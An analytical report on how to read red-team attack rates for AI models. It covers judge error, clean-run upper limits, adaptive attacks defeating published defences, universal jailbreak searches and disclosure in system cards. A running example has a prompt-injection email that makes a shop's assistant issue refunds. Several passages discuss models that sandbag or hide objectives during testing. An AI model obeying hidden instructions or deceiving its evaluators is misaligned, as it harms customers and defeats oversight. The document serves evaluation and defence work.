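| Kind of harm | Unsafe without jailbreak | Unsafe with jailbreak | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The two decimal places suggest more precision than the test supports. With 24 seed prompts and eight systems, each baseline figure is based on 192 responses, so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe responses. There are far more responses under attack, but they come from the same 24 requests, and another 24 might give different results. The baselines also aren't typical of ordinary use, because the team kept only requests that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of 12 systems in a screening round, and favoured those that most of the systems had handled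 safely.

The bigger difficulty is the benchmark's automated judge, which, measured against human labels, missed 16.4% of unsafe responses (a TPR of 83.6%) and flagged 37.9% of safe ones (the FPR). With these error rates, the formula gives an expected rate of at least 37.9% for any system, including one that never misbehaves, but the benchmark reports 11.08% and 18.65%. The judge must therefore have had a much lower FPR on the benchmark's responses than on the human-labelled ones, which came from a different mix of 15 seed prompts, ten attacks and 12 systems. This means nobody can use the published error rates to correct the published results.

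The labels also have limits. Nine people labelled an initial 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdict (0.88), but one person labelled the other 819.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as precise estimates, but consider the judge stable enough to compare systems. That is optimistic, because comparisons need the judge's errors to be similar across systems, and they acknowledge that the errors may vary. The gap also depends on the errors being similar for jailbreaks and plain requests, and they found responses to jailbreaks harder to judge. If the judge's false alarms were about eight points more frequent on attacked responses, that alone would produce the overall gap of 7.57 points. The 21-point gap for the smaller systems would be much harder to explain this way.

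An earlier version of the benchmark reported a gap of 19.8 points for text systems. MLCommons has since changed the systems, requests, attacks and judge, so the difference between the two results does not by itself show that models have become safer. MLCommons does not conclude that they have.

### What to print beside a rate

Nguyen and colleagues and Chouldechova and colleagues both list what researchers should record, and the first list runs to several pages because its purpose is to let someone repeat the whole experiment. A reader who only wants to understand a published rate needs less. The minimum is:

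- the goals, and how the testers chose them
- the system under test, its settings and the attacker's access
- the success criterion, in words, with any score threshold
- the counting rule, the maximum number of tries per goal and when the testers stopped
- the raw counts, including trials that failed to run
- an interval, with a note of what it leaves out
- the judge, with both error rates for this system and this attack
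- the result without the attack, after the same number of tries per goal

The shop's testers can fit nearly all of this into a short note beside the 7%. They sent the same email, which contained a hidden instruction, to the recorded version of the assistant 200 times, from an ordinary customer account and about a new order each time. A trial counted as a success if the payment record changed to "refunded" in test mode. This happened in 14 of 200 completed trials (7%, 95% interval 4% to 11%) and in none of 100 trials without the instruction. The interval applies only to this email. If the testers add the 52% chance of at least one success in ten tries, they should label it as a calculation and state that it assumes the tries are independent.

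## What does it show when the testers fail to break the system?

In the retest at the end of June, the shop's testers sent the email from finding RA-03 another 200 times with the new payment rule on and got no refunds. The true success rate could still be above 0%. An email that works once in 500 attempts on average would fail in all 200 attempts about two times out of three.

### From no successes to an upper limit

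By the formula for repeated tries, n independent trials that each succeed with probability p all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes, so the testers can look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials, this limit is close to 3 divided by the number of trials, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. With 200 trials, the limit is about 1.5%.

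At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 78% chance of at least one refund. This is the worst case that the retest doesn't rule out, not a forecast. The shop also has evidence that the formula doesn't include, because an engineer can read the payment rule. The upper limit matters more when there is no rule to read, as when a developer retrains a model to ignore hidden instructions and can only count how many attacks succeed afterwards.

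The retest is strong evidence that the old email now works less often than it did. If it still worked 7% of the time, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be about one in two million. Even at 4%, the lower end of the original interval, the chance would be about one in 3,500.

But all 200 trials used the same email, so the retest sampled only one hostile email. With n = 1, the formula gives an upper limit of 95%, which rules out almost nothing.

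### How far a clean result should move belief

An upper limit shows which rates remain possible, but not how much an auditor should change their mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint by a single author at APIsec Research Labs, calculates this by comparing two possible systems. The unsafe one fails at a rate p_u and the acceptable one at a lower rate p_s. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result from the unsafe system, divided by its probability from the acceptable one:

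Λ = [(1 − p_u) ÷ (1 − p_s)]^n

The auditor multiplies their earlier odds that the system is unsafe by Λ. The clean result is strong evidence that the system is acceptable if Λ is close to 0, but almost no evidence if Λ is close to 1.

Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used public list of harmful requests. In that example, the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate. The table assumes the auditor starts with even odds.

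| Unsafe rate | Acceptable rate | Λ after 520 clean results | Auditor's remaining belief that the system is unsafe | Chance that the unsafe system passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 59% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% | 95% |

A system that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a clean result would be surprising. A system that fails 0.1% of the time would average about one failure in every two such tests, so the auditor should expect a clean result anyway. A clean result therefore does little to distinguish the 0.1% system from a perfect one, as the likelihood ratio Λ only falls to 0.59.

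The formula also gives the number of clean trials an auditor needs:

n ≥ ln τ ÷ ln[(1 − p_u) ÷ (1 − p_s)]

Here τ is the largest value of Λ that the auditor will accept. Kaur derives it from the stakes. If the auditor starts with even odds and considers wrongly clearing an unsafe system 100 times worse than needlessly delaying a safe one, τ is 0.01. The auditor then needs 915 clean trials for a 1% rate, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. The shop's testers spent 90 euros on computing for 400 emails, so tests of these three sizes would cost roughly 200, 2,000 and 21,000 euros in computing alone.

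Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, by a factor of 1.4 in the 1% case. Both results favour the acceptable system, since even one failure in 520 is fewer than the unsafe system would normally produce, but the clean result favours it more. Kaur acknowledges that a failure testers can reproduce shows that the failure is possible, which no clean result can settle.

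### Could the testers have broken an unsafe system?

A team that never breaks anything will produce clean results for every client. Kaur therefore rewrites the formula with two different probabilities. The testers' procedure breaks an unsafe system with probability q₁ and an acceptable one with probability q₀, and

Λ = [(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]^n

The figures below are illustrations, not measurements of real teams.

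| Testing procedure | q₁ | q₀ | Λ after one clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks most unsafe systems and few acceptable ones | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Rarely breaks anything | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Appears to break nearly everything | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The procedure in the last row might use a judge that counts almost any answer as a success. Its attack success rate would then be high, but its occasional failures would not help readers tell which kind of system it had tested.

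To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a system they know has the weakness. For the shop's testers, this was the copy with the payment rule switched off. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures break them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a system known to be acceptable. If a model recognises tests and behaves better during them, the control would also make the testers look more effective than they are.

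### Independence and fixed scoring

The formulas assume independent trials, but test prompts are seldom independent. Authors often write a few templates and then vary the wording, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the upper limit after a run with no successful attacks rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends modeling the clustering itself to calculate the published interval.

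Attempts by a skilled human tester are even less independent, because the tester reads each reply before writing the next email. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many emails it contains, and counts a second trial only when another team starts again without seeing the first team's work. An auditor who counted the emails in a 400-email campaign as 400 trials would get a meaningless upper limit of 0.75% from the rule of three.

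Kaur's results also hold only for a fixed scoring rule, and changing the rule can make the same test far more informative. The 27 false promises in the retest show that the email was still fooling the assistant, which counting only refunds would have missed. When the serious event is rare, counting a more frequent one helps, as long as the two are connected. That connection needs checking, because here a false promise leads to an apology, while a wrongful refund costs 180 euros.

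Even a large, well-scored test covers only the kind of input it contains. Kaur compared two public lists of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures of text similarity, the listed requests resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real messages. But the real messages were mostly ordinary use, so the comparison can't show how well the lists represent real attackers.

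### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

Testing a system against a fixed list of attacks usually makes it look more secure than it is, because developers can train against the list or tune a filter until it blocks every attack on it. An attacker comes later and can adapt to the defence.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The team chose and tuned an attack for each defence. Some attacks used the target's internal calculations, some used an attacking model that learned from feedback, and others searched through many variations of a text. More than 500 people also took part in a red-teaming competition. Attacks succeeded more than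 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Two of the defences try to keep the model focused on its user's task, much as the shop might remind its assistant to ignore instructions in emails. A benchmark's stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the tuned search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely exploited the scoring.

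They also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much it would cost to break. The shop's thief, with 500 euros, might do much worse than they did. The results can't be used to rank the 12 defences, since the team tested them on different benchmarks. The finding that does carry over to the shop is that a near-zero success rate for stock attacks is weak evidence of how tailored ones would fare. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) reached the same result in a setting closer to the refund assistant's, breaking all eight defences it tested with a separate attack designed for each.

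Some defences have since improved. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from a non-profit research group, describes a search for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI combined over 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones for each model.

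| Model | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The rule of three suits the random attacks unusually well because FAR.AI drew them from a defined collection. With no successes in 1,000 attempts, the success rate for random combinations of these techniques could still be as high as 0.3%. The $14,200 figure is a lower limit on the cost of this search method, which never succeeded, and a cleverer attacker might pay less.

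Failing to break a system in one domain also doesn't show that it is secure in others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's paper on its methods, reports that expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor. The successor had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. It reran old jailbreaks to check that they no longer worked and also ran new rounds of automated attacks. Readers need both results because a fixed list of old jailbreaks doesn't test resistance to new attacks. Neither OpenAI's claim nor FAR.AI's result overturns the findings of Nasr and colleagues, because OpenAI tested its own product and FAR.AI used only public techniques.

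### Effort as evidence

When determined testers nearly always get in eventually, the effort they needed is more informative than the fact that they succeeded. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system, using a publicly known flaw. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so a pass-or-fail result would have shown no progress.

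The time needed to break a system's safeguards for one use doesn't apply to its other uses. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, put the time at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also said open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences, and found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

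In spring 2026, AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's then newest chatbot, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* probably describes the same test and reports that a universal jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. The earlier test, which took seven hours, concerned a different kind of misuse, so the shorter time doesn't show that defences had weakened.

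The number of hours testers need to break a system also depends on their access. In its work with UK AISI on biological safeguards, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes, versions of its models without some protections, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off individual safeguards so that the team could attack the others separately. An equally skilled outsider without this access would probably need longer. Estimates of expert hours also go out of date as attacks are automated. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

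Counting attempts avoids some of these problems. Raconteur reports that AISI's evaluations of 22 anonymised models involved 1.8 million attempts and produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, a rate of about 3.4%. Every model was vulnerable, despite the low rate per attempt.

The Frontier Model Forum wants a jailbreak's rating to reflect how much effort it takes to find. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft that scores "ease of discovery" from zero to three, alongside three other properties. The draft is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

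The shop's clean retest was too short to show much about new attacks. Suppose the testers' first wrongful refund in June came after 22 hours and 61 emails, and that during the retest they spent six hours looking for a way round the payment rule. If a weakness takes 22 hours to find on average and is equally likely to turn up in any hour, six hours of testing will find nothing about 76% of the time (e^(−6/22)). The testers would probably have found nothing even if the new system were as weak as the old one. Another 120 hours without success would be much better evidence, because the same calculation gives only a 0.4% chance of that. These percentages are rough, because one observed time is a poor estimate of an average.

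### Claims that more testing can't settle

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no amount of red teaming is enough for some claims. Their main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that has none. In Kaur's terms, q₁ equals q₀, so Λ is 1 however many trials the testers run.

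They call the resulting mismatch the "audit gap". For each law or guideline, they estimate how much model access its safety claims assume and how much independent evaluators can normally get. They place both on a five-step scale, from watching the model's behaviour, through documents and partial or full access to its internals, up to access embedded in the state. The gap is the distance between the two. In their examples, evaluators can't close the gap for California's SB 53 with the tools now in wide use, but better access arrangements could close the one for Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. Singapore's AI Verify testing framework partly avoids the problem because many of its claims concern behaviour that testers can observe.

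These ratings depend on how one reads the laws. Article 55, for instance, doesn't require anyone to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their ratings are partly a matter of judgement, and they checked only four of their 21 instruments against the original legal text. But their logical point doesn't depend on the ratings, and it applies to any report that treats good behaviour in a test as proof of what a model would do when it believes nobody is testing it.

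AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for models that deliberately underperformed, and found no case in which a model reasoned openly about doing so. The rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.1% on the rate of underperformance, but only for the kinds the monitor can recognise. AISI says models might be underperforming in ways its monitors can't detect.

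One could object to Seth and Sankarapu that bounded claims are still useful, since regulators approve aircraft and medical devices based on limited tests and probabilities, without proof that failure is impossible. Seth and Sankarapu accept this for claims that testers can break into observable parts, including claims about specified robustness and narrow limits on capability. They resist the comparison for claims about hidden objectives, because engineers understand how aircraft fail far better than anyone understands how AI models might.

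This leaves less disagreement than the title of their paper suggests. "No customer email can trigger a refund without a recorded return" is a claim about observable events, so the shop can support it by testing the system and inspecting the payment rule. A developer's claim that its model would never deceive its operators is much harder to support. Seth and Sankarapu propose examining the model's internal activity, for instance with probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in that activity. They cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But AISI's probes for deliberate underperformance, which worked well on small models, lost accuracy on a larger model with a more complex task. Internal evidence may make such claims easier to support, but it will need its own error rates.

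### Wording a negative result

A report of a failed attack should be explicit about what the testers could have missed. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues define are explicit in the same way.

| Wording that a clean test supports | Wording that it does not support |
|---|---|
| "The June email produced no refunds in 200 trials with the payment rule on. Success rates up to 1.5% remain possible for this email (95% upper limit)." | "The shop has eliminated prompt injection." |
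| "Two testers with a customer account spent six hours looking for a way round the rule and found none." | "Nobody can get round the rule." |
| "None of 520 independent requests of this type drew a harmful answer. Rates up to 0.57% remain possible for such requests." | "The model refuses harmful requests." |
| "None of our 1,500 attacks worked on more than three quarters of the requests in any domain." | "The model did not fail once." |
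| "Our monitor flagged no deliberate underperformance in 2,700 transcripts." | "The model does not hide its abilities." |

The subheading of *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* says that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once." But under FAR.AI's definition, an attack that unlocked 70% of the requests in every domain would not have counted as a universal jailbreak. In the same press release, FAR.AI is more careful about its minimum standard for safeguards, which it says a model can meet without being secure.

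The shop should decide what it wants to claim before the retest begins, because the claim determines how many trials it needs. To claim with 95% confidence that the old email works less than 0.5% of the time, it needs 598 trials without a refund. It must also report every batch of trials. An email that works 0.5% of the time produces no refunds in about 37% of batches of 200, so a shop that runs three batches and publishes only the best one has about a 75% chance of reporting no refunds.

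## What do published reports disclose today?

The furniture shop didn't build the model behind its assistant, so it depends on what others choose to publish about how well that model resists attack. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much readers can learn about the testing from such reports. They used 25 earlier papers to list what a report should contain, scored 20 published reports and 21 governance frameworks against that list, and interviewed ten experts.

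### What 20 reports left out

The audit card's six features cover who the auditors are, what they evaluate and when the result expires, how they run and score the evaluation, what access and resources they have, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. For each feature, auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit limitations. The features apply to evaluations of every kind and don't include severity or repair, so security testers have to add those.

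The 20 reports date from 2023 to early 2025 and cover leading models. Staufer and colleagues scored each report on each feature and principle, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The average score was 0.86. They rated only the reporting, so a report that said it had no outside review and explained why could get full marks for that item.

| Item | Reports without it, out of 20 |
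|---|---|
| Conditions under which the result expires | 20 |
| How the auditors were selected, conflicts of interest, or contract terms | 17 |
| Auditors' background | 17 |
| Peer review or quality checks before publication | 16 |
| Access, computing power and time | 13 |
| Auditors' expertise | 8 |
| Assumptions | 8 |
| Limitations | 2 |

Outside evaluators did only slightly better than developers. The published scores average about 0.98 for the seven outside reports and 0.80 for the 13 from developers. All seven outside reports scored zero on how the evaluators were chosen and paid. These include the joint evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 by the British and American government institutes, although those evaluations scored well on scope and limitations. The three reports that scored above zero on this criterion came from developers and mostly described contracts with people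 who provided a human baseline.

The governance frameworks gave authors little reason to disclose more. Only eight of the 21 frameworks required or recommended disclosure about the integrity of the process, and only two about access and resources. None of the six company policies covered access.

These counts are a baseline for 2025. The sample was small, the scale was coarse, and the reports were chosen for their focus on leading models. Under AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, reports should now include several of the missing items, so a new count might show better disclosure.

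### One attack rate, with and without its conditions

Some developers now publish much more detailed attack figures. In February 2026, Anthropic released a 212-page system card for Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, the card breaks down prompt-injection results by where the attack arrives, how many attempts the attacker gets, and whether safeguards are on.

The success rate of prompt-injection attacks on Opus 4.6 depends on the environment, the number of attempts and whether safeguards are in place, so no single figure summarizes it. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked, even without safeguards. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

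Together, the success rates after one attempt and after 200 show that the attempts weren't independent. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, attackers would have reached about 86% of their targets within ten tries, but they reached fewer than that in 200. They probably reached some targets quickly and never reached about a fifth of them. A buyer would want to know which kind of target its own system resembles.

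The percentages alone don't show how many targets there were. They match 11 and 8 out of 14, but also many larger totals. With 14 targets, the difference would be three targets, and the 95% intervals would be 52% to 92% without safeguards and 33% to 79% with them. Those intervals overlap too much to be sure that the safeguards helped, but the same percentages from 1,400 targets would leave little doubt.

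*Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, gives success rates for attacks through a web browser. For Opus 4.6, the rate is 80.41% without safeguards and 7.43% with them. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, the rates are 0.68% and 0.00%. The summary gives a count only for the 0.68%, which is 1 in 148. The other percentages also fit a total of 148, which would make the improvement from 0.68% to zero a difference of one successful attack. Zero successes in 148 independent trials would still allow a true rate of up to 2.0%. The reader also needs to know whether the 148 are attempts or scenarios, because a scenario may give the attacker many attempts.

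### OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6, and what outsiders add

The July 2026 edition of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card has a prompt-injection section of one paragraph and one table. A higher score means the model resisted more attacks.

| Model | Connectors (links to outside services) | Search and function-calling, with stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
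| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The section describes these as known attacks that hide instructions in tool output. It doesn't give the number of attacks, the number of attempts allowed for each, or how success was judged. If 0.910 is the rate for single attempts, an attacker with ten independent tries would succeed at least once about 61% of the time. The 0.910 figure is much more reassuring if each attack already had many tries.

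The number of trials also affects how reliably the table can compare models. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper version, scored 0.946 on the second test, better than Sol, but with about 200 attacks per model, chance could easily explain the difference. If the same difference appeared over several thousand independent attacks, chance would no longer explain it, and a customer might reasonably prefer the cheaper model.

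The shop's assistant reads email, so the shop would probably focus on the perfect score for connectors. However, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had added new results to the card by August. Attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often than attacks typed directly into the chat, which rarely worked. Because system cards can change, citations should include the edition's date. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) makes this easier.

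OpenAI calls its jailbreak scores "directional rather than definitive" and expects more variation when the attacker has a large budget, because both the model and the grader then have to withstand every attack. It found GPT-5.6 Sol about as resistant to jailbreaks as recent predecessors.

OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent chip-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI's outside search of the same model was far smaller. At a hypothetical price of $1 per chip-hour, OpenAI's search would have cost about 50 times FAR.AI's stated lower limit of $14,200.

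Still, FAR.AI's result is easier to interpret, because a reader can calculate an upper limit from its count of random attacks and its definition of success. Computing hours alone aren't enough for that calculation, because they don't show how many distinct attacks the search tried or how many worked.

Results from outside testers can also reach readers without the test conditions needed to interpret them. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch article, covers a public tracker by the security startup Gray Swan. In Gray Swan's tests of indirect prompt injection, the "probability of compromise across 15 different attacks" was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This could mean the average success rate of the 15 attacks or the chance that at least one of them works. If it means the latter,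 and the attacks were independent and equally strong, each would succeed against Nemotron about 17% of the time.

Gray Swan discloses the kind of information that all seven outside reports lacked in 2025. It says it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control. It has also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model came out as the most vulnerable, so the relationship doesn't seem to have led to a favorable score.

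### Testing a model and testing a product

A model's name may not identify which form of it a customer uses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company sells in two forms. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when the Fable product's classifiers block a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. An attacker who asks Fable for hacking help may therefore face a classifier and two models. UK AISI, METR and the company Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release, but testing that model alone can't show how well the whole product resists attack.

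Help Net Security also reports Anthropic's figure of about 55% fewer blocked requests than in Fable 5.1, and its claim that the safeguards are just as robust. Both can be true if all the newly permitted requests are harmless, but the drop in blocks isn't evidence of robustness, because it would look the same if some of those requests were attacks. To support the claim, Anthropic would need to compare attack success rates for the two versions.

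Testing without safeguards causes the opposite problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports agent tests run without the additional safeguards that the company uses in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation that Anthropic reports, but it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings. Customers who use Anthropic's own products may be better protected than these results suggest. The shop builds its own assistant, so it has to find out which production safeguards come with the model and which it must supply itself.

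An audit of the shop's product would begin with the payment record. In finding RA-03, the testers counted refunds, and the 200-euro rule limited the loss from each one. A model evaluation contains none of this, because the evaluators can't know what the assistant is allowed to pay. Another shop with different tools couldn't use the product audit to learn how often its own assistant would fail.

Models with similar safety scores can also behave very differently in a product. Reco, a security company, tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and found nearly identical scores. But Fable returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus 1%, while Opus usually explained why it was refusing. A model evaluation could count both empty responses and explained refusals as successful defences. In the shop's inbox, an empty response leaves a customer without an answer, and a thief who learned to trigger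 one might disrupt the service. The auditor would also want to know whether the model, a separate filter or a technical fault had produced the empty response.

### Judge errors, severity and repairs

In the December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI acknowledges that grader errors explain some of the apparent failures on a jailbreak test and that the rest seem to reflect a real decline. It doesn't give the share due to grader errors, which could be a tenth or nine tenths. Readers could correct the score if OpenAI published the grader's false positive and false negative rates.

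OpenAI also discloses that it removed requests that all its models had consistently handled safely, because the test had become too easy. The change makes models easier to compare but lowers their scores. For example, a model that fails on 6 of 300 requests has a safe rate of 98%. Removing 200 requests that no model fails would lower that rate to 94%, even though the model's behaviour hadn't changed. A reader who didn't know about the removal might think the model had become less safe.

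Reports that use severity labels also need to disclose findings at the lower severity levels. Anthropic states that it has found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak in Opus 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. This could be true if there were no jailbreaks at all or if there were 20 at the next level down.

When developers report a fix, they often give a success rate or a general assurance. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks a known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". The technique had prompted US export controls. If each attempt still had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If "cases" means different harmful requests, the attacker might pick one that the classifier doesn't block.

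According to the security vendor Penligent, four private red-team organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI mitigated their findings before launch. Penligent points out that the mitigations cover only the findings that OpenAI received and reproduced, so a variant of a known attack could still work. OpenAI describes a sound procedure for jailbreaks reported later, which is to reproduce them, mitigate them and test again. The useful record for an auditor would be the result of each retest.

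Developers sometimes publish unfavourable results. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that, after jailbreak resistance had declined, it adjusted the boundaries of what both models refuse. He praises OpenAI for admitting this plainly and says the problem is only partly mitigated.

The table below sets one published statement beside each item on a security reader's checklist.

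| Item | Published statement | What the reader needs beside it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Anthropic: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model | Which form the testers attacked, and which model answered |
| Safeguards | VentureBeat: 78.6% without, 57.1% with | The safeguards by name |
| Testers and access | Penligent: four private organisations tested GPT-5.6 | What they could see and change |
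| Effort | OpenAI: over 700,000 chip-hours | Attacks tried and attacks that worked |
| Number of trials | *Prompt Injection Robustness*: 1 in 148 | Whether these are attempts or scenarios |
| Counting rule | UA.News: 94.3% "across 15 different attacks" | Whether this is an average or at least one success |
| Judge error | OpenAI: "some" errors due to the grader | Both error rates |
| Severity | Anthropic: no critical jailbreak found | The number at each lower level |
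| Fix status | Poireault: over 99% of cases blocked | Number of cases, and whether attackers could adapt |
| Omitted material | OpenAI: consistently safe examples removed | How many, and the score with them included |

### "Not tested" and "not reported"

The dash for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's July table could mean that nobody ran the stronger test on that model, that OpenAI ran it but left out the result, or that the result wasn't comparable. Readers can't tell whether resistance rose steadily from 0.697 to 0.910 or whether GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor. A one-sentence footnote would be enough to explain the dash.

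Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 handles some omissions better by explaining them. It says Anthropic may skip expensive tests, such as trials of how much a model helps people with a task, for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. It also says Anthropic plans to drop a biology test from future cards and describes its doubts about what the test measures, so later readers can find out why the test is missing.

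The shop's testers could use the labels "not tested", "tested, result withheld" and "does not apply". Depending on the label, the shop can pay for a missing test, ask to see a withheld result, or check whether the reason for leaving something out still holds.

### Why reports are brief, and whether the reasons hold

Evaluators told Staufer and colleagues that they often leave out how testers were selected and trained because they lack time, or because they think the technical details are enough to show the quality of the work. One described evaluations as so chaotic that even the time spent is hard to measure. Companies also want to release models quickly, and outside evaluators depend on companies to grant access voluntarily. Staufer and colleagues accept that fuller reports could be a burden, especially for small organisations.

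Reporting every experiment in full is a real burden, but that hardly justifies leaving out the items that were most often missing in 2025. Testers know before they start who is paying them and what access they have, and they can write this down in minutes. Staufer and colleagues suggest adding such facts to existing system cards, with redactions where necessary and testers' backgrounds anonymized or combined. They also concede that a disclosure can be false, so an auditor still has to check it.

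Developers also save space by referring to earlier documents, as Anthropic does for several biology evaluations in its Mythos 5.1 card. This works as long as the test stays the same, but Anthropic had updated one of the evaluations, a set of virology questions with images. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one, they scored 0.55 and 0.59, which reverses the order a reader would find in the old card. Anthropic prints both sets of scores and doesn't consider the differences meaningful.

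Longer reports wouldn't necessarily help. Even thezvi, who reviews these cards regularly, skips sections that look exactly as he expects, though he thinks they need to be there in case something goes wrong. His complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* is about the decisions the figures are supposed to support. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher cybersecurity threshold, and he asks, "What results would have changed Anthropic's mind?" The earlier Mythos 5.1 card gave numerical thresholds for some biology tests, but the overall judgement also drew on experts' ratings. A developer could answer much of his objection by publishing, before testing, which results would lead it to delay a release or add safeguards.

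## How much attack detail can a report publish?

If the furniture shop published the email from finding RA-03, other shops could send it to their own assistants and quickly learn whether they had the same weakness, but a thief could also send it to those shops. Some other details, such as the date of the retest, would help an auditor without helping a thief. The wording of the hidden instruction would help both a good deal, because the testers spent 22 hours looking for an email that worked, and publishing it would save the next person that search.

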